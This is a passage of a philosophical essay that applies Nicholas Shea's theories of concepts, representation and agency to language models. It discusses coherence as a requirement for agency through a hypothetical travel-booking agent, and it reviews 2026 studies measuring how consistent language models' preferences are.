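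Giving a language model a memory does not by itself produce the kind of thinking Shea describes. His book discusses a simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, in which a language model controls each character and keeps a record of the character's past events. The system selects memories that are recent, important and relevant, and adds them to the model's input. Shea argues that memories used in this way are just further cues for responses that training has already built in. To go beyond those responses, the system would have to reason about the memories in a general way. It also scores relevance by comparing the current situation with every stored event, which is the exhaustive search that the frame problem is about. Computers can do far more of this searching than people can, so the problem may take longer to limit them.

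The evidence for general reasoning, a question Fisher left open, is much stronger than it was. Language models now write long mathematical proofs that pass a computer's check of every step, and it is hard to see how they could do this with content-specific inferences alone. But Shea points out that even human flexibility might come from a clever system of special-purpose inferences, without freely recombinable parts. The same could be true of a model, so impressive output does not show that it has concepts, even on the undemanding definition. To show that, researchers would need to find the same internal state serving the same function in many unrelated thoughts.

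Training on language might help a model acquire concepts in Shea's sense. Heemskerk and Piccinini suggest in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* that Shea's labels may be the brain's encodings of words, or something close to them. If so, a language model's representations of words could be fairly similar to the label in a human concept. Shea regards the role of language as unsettled. He mentions tasks such as remembering a sequence of positions around an octagon, in which people may combine elements in a general way without using language.

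Beckmann and Queloz use a less demanding standard than Shea in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They say a model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects the different ways something can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would seem to qualify, since it responds to pictures as well as text. That alone would not qualify it under even Shea's undemanding definition, because a feature can unite many appearances of a bridge without combining freely with other features. Beckmann and Queloz reserve "principled understanding" for cases where a model stops relying on memorised facts and instead uses a compact circuit that connects them. This is closer to non-content-specific computation, at least within the domain the circuit covers.

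### Is there a global playground?

The most obvious candidate for a global playground in a language model is its context, which is the text and images it is working with, including any reasoning it has written out. Later steps can draw on any part of the context, so the information is shared. But Shea's playground also combines the information into a representation of one situation. Beckmann and Queloz report that models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. If each mechanism only made some next words more or less likely, the model could produce sensible text without ever forming such a representation.

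Researchers could test this with the chair and the car by showing a model a photograph of a car with its back seat up, telling it in writing that two children are coming along, and asking about the chair. They could then alter the activations that represent the seat, so that they represent it as folded down, and see whether the model's answers about the chair and the children change to match. The Othello-GPT experiment was similar, but it covered a single narrow domain. Nobody seems to have shown the same thing for a general-purpose model across vision, space and language. Shea wrote in 2025 that a global playground might be "just around the computational corner", or might be far beyond anything that current or near-future systems can do.

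## When do a system's representations make it an agent?

Developers call many language-model systems agents because they carry out tasks by running programs and using websites. Shea asks what it takes for an AI system to be an agent in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a paper for a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on representation in neuroscience and AI. In a summary on the *Brains Blog* in April 2026, he says that representing goals and working out how to achieve them is only part of being an agent. An agent also needs some coherence, by which he loosely means that it should not act in ways that undermine its own goals. A system without coherence can represent its situation accurately and still get nothing done, because what it does on one occasion cancels what it did on another.

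### Two views of representation

Instrumentalists about representation hold that to represent something is to behave in a certain pattern. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having that goal. Realist theories, such as varitel semantics, hold that representations are actual states inside the system, which it uses in its calculations.

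Instrumentalists ascribe goals only when doing so helps predict behaviour, so any system they count as having goals must behave with some coherence. Suppose someone keeps taking the milk out of the fridge and putting it straight back. We can't predict this by supposing that they want milk in their tea or want to keep the milk cold, so an instrumentalist has little reason to ascribe either goal. A realist who could examine the person's brain might find both goals there, each controlling behaviour for a few seconds at a time.

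Shea thinks realists can ascribe representations without first finding coherence. Varitel semantics does require some past success, but two states could each have got their content by helping with a different task, so they might not work well together.

Sprevak and Fallon, who introduced the special issue, suggest that realists should perhaps start ascribing representations to an agent all together instead of one by one. In his own summary, Shea more modestly leaves realist theories of representation as they are and adds a requirement to the account of agency. On this view, the person with the milk could really have both goals, and the conflict would only make them less of an agent.

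### Outcome-directedness and goal-directedness

Shea draws a similar distinction between accounts of AI agency. In accounts based on *outcome-directedness*, agency depends only on a system's behaviour and the outcomes it produces. Accounts based on *goal-directedness* also require real internal representations that help produce the behaviour. This is close to what Long and colleagues (2024) call "robust" agency. For example, a chess program that won by looking up stored moves could be outcome-directed towards checkmate, but it would be goal-directed only if it represented checkmate as a goal and used that representation to choose its moves.

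Shea argues that outcome-directedness ensures some coherence, because a system that keeps undoing its own work will not reliably produce the outcome. He thinks accounts of goal-directedness have largely overlooked coherence. They describe how a system represents its goals and calculates how to achieve them. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, for example, describes a system's agency by its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on its surroundings, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. Coherence is not on the list, although long-term planning would presumably need some of it.

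A behaviour-based account guarantees more coherence the more behaviour it uses to identify a goal. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, identifies a system's goal by which changes in its circumstances the system adapts to. It defines coherence as how similar the goal is from one decision to the next. On this definition, a system could have a clear goal at each decision but very little coherence overall. Shea's contrast works best for accounts that identify goals from long stretches of behaviour.

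*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both behavioural tests and attempts to locate goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, it would be hard to show that a system was undermining its own goals, since observers could disagree about what those goals were. Shea's requirement can be tested only as well as the realist theory of content it relies on.

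### Why better goal pursuit is not enough

Shea's example is a person who wants both food and social status. At a buffet, he avoids gorging himself because his friends would think less of him. To act coherently, he has to weigh the two goals fairly consistently. If he went hungry at lunch to impress his friends and then gorged himself in front of them at dinner, he would have gone hungry for nothing.

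The argument for coherence mechanisms runs roughly as follows:

1. As a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, there is more risk that one action will undermine what another was meant to achieve.
2. Working out the best action at a given moment does not remove this risk, because the system may weigh its goals differently a moment later.
3. A system that keeps changing the weights will be worse at achieving any of its goals.
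4. So an account of agency based on internal representations should include whatever keeps the trade-offs between goals relatively stable.

The device on a track from Shea's earlier book has only one destination, so it has no goals to trade off. A system that can pursue many goals by many routes has far more opportunities to undermine its own goals.

Shea does not expect agents to be perfectly coherent, and he says that substantial incoherence is normal in human action. He treats agency as having several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system's mechanisms for pursuing goals are and how sophisticated its mechanisms for coherence are. A system that plans very well could therefore still be less of an agent than one that also has sophisticated mechanisms for coherence.

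### A travel agent with two instructions

Suppose a company tells a language-model agent to keep travel costs down and make sure staff arrive rested. On Monday the agent compares two ways of getting someone to a meeting. Flying the day before and staying the night would cost £300, while an overnight flight would cost £180, so it books the overnight flight. On Tuesday it notices that the traveller will land at six in the morning, and it pays £150 for a hotel room where they can sleep for a few hours. The trip now costs £330, which is £30 more than the option the agent turned down, and the traveller will get less sleep.

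Each booking follows one of the instructions, but no fixed trade-off between money and rest would lead to both bookings. If a good night's sleep is worth more than £120 to the company, the agent should have chosen the earlier flight. If it is worth less, the agent should not have paid £150 for part of a night. A simpler program that could only book the cheapest flight could not have made this mistake.

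Developers could try to prevent this incoherence by training the model on how whole trips turn out, or by having the surrounding software put a fixed value on rest and check each booking against the earlier ones. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same language model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on this software, including how it stores memories and when it retries a step. If the software does the checking, the language model itself may be no more coherent than before, so the best candidate for an agent is the model and the software together.

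### Does coherence need its own mechanism?

Shea accepts that more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals promote some coherence. If the travel agent had compared whole trips before booking anything, it would have found that the earlier flight was better than the combination it ended up with. But to be coherent, a planner must also rank the possible outcomes in much the same way over time. An agent that always compared whole trips could still book the earlier flight on Monday, cancel it at a loss after a reminder about costs on Tuesday, and book it again after a complaint about tiredness on Wednesday.

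A system with one fixed ranking of every outcome would avoid this, and it might have no separate part that deals with conflicts. Shea's requirement seems loose enough to include such a system, since he writes of "principles or mechanisms" and says engineers could provide the necessary capacities through architecture or training. This looseness makes his claim easier to accept but less informative, because almost anything that kept the trade-offs stable might qualify.

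Shea says that these capacities should be directed at consistency. His theory of task functions suggests one way to make that more precise, although he does not apply it in his summary. A process would be directed at consistency if selection or learning had preserved it because it made the system's actions fit together. It would not be enough for the actions to fit together by luck, or because the system had never faced a conflict. Researchers would have to look at how developers trained a language-model agent, as well as what it does, to find out whether it met this standard.

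### A better agent, or an agent at all?

Shea's argument that incoherent systems achieve less shows that coherence makes a system a better agent, but not that a system must be coherent to be an agent. Someone who keeps changing careers may never get far in any of them, but they are still an agent.

The case for requiring a minimum amount of coherence is stronger when nothing connects the goals at all. If a room has a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18, both machines can be working properly, but it would be odd to call the pair a single agent with conflicting desires, since nothing determines how much either temperature matters to the pair. A system whose goals took turns controlling it, with no way to weigh one against another, would be rather like this. The person who changes careers is different, because they can at least compare the careers and regret the choice.

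The requirement of "some unity of purpose" in Shea's title suggests that he has a minimum in mind. But in his summary, he describes systems as becoming more "agentive" along this dimension and gives no threshold. The summary is therefore more useful for comparing how agentive two AI systems are than for deciding whether either is an agent.

In the abstract for *Is Agency a Matter of Choice and Decision or Behavioural Control?*, a talk at the University of Sussex in March 2026, Shea argues that human agency is mostly about controlling physical movement over time, and that philosophers have focused too much on the moment of choice. Even biting an apple requires coordinating the fingers, arm, jaw and tongue while staying alert to threats and to the body's changing needs. Shea sees a "deep difference" between this and the "agentic" capacities of AI systems, which concentrate on the most intellectual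 parts of agency. Coherence, such as perfectly consistent bookings by the travel agent, would not remove that difference.

### How consistent are language models?

Several studies from the second half of 2026, or just before it, measure how consistent language models' choices are. They appeared after Shea's summary, so they are not part of his evidence. They build on work by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes largely fit a single ranking, and that the fit is better in more capable models.

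Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and produced weaker and stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. In an invented example, a country's press becomes a little freer at each step. Models then chose between every step and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose step five over another statement at least as often as it chooses step four over that statement.

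Across 16 model setups, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never went backwards. The share ranged from 10.1%, for a model with pre-training only, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time. So they could usually tell which step was better, but their other choices did not always reflect it.

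The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole sequence, though most sequences did show a clear trend. But a model that gives the same answer at every step passes, so the test can also be lenient. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score partly because its average results hardly changed from step to step.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini's from 54.1% to 74.3%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. But in their own results, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%, so it does not reliably serve as a coherence mechanism.

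Whether more capable models are more consistent depends on the test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Across 20 models, more capable ones had fewer cycles on one set of questions, with a correlation of −0.67. On another set, the correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few cycles in choices between investments, but models broke the rule that adding an option should not change how they choose between the existing ones.

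Some inconsistency could just be noise around a stable ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this with a condition that any such ranking should satisfy. If p(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, and both p(A, B) and p(B, C) are at least 0.5, then

p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

A model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this condition more than random noise around one ranking could explain. Several rankings predict the choices better than one does. This pattern is closer to the problem Shea describes, in which a system weighs its goals differently from one occasion to the next.

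However, a model can choose an outcome in a hypothetical question without pursuing it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their work. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as policies or saving the lives of particular groups. A single ranking for each model and type of outcome predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told them that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

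Judges who could not see the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to do better, because urging them to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promises had some effect, because the models tended to write worse when winning would fund something harmful.

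These models made coherent choices but did not work harder for the outcomes they chose. An instrumentalist who looked only at the choices might ascribe stable goals to the models, but would have much less reason to after also looking at what the models wrote. For a realist, the results leave open whether the models represent the outcomes as goals or only rank them when asked.
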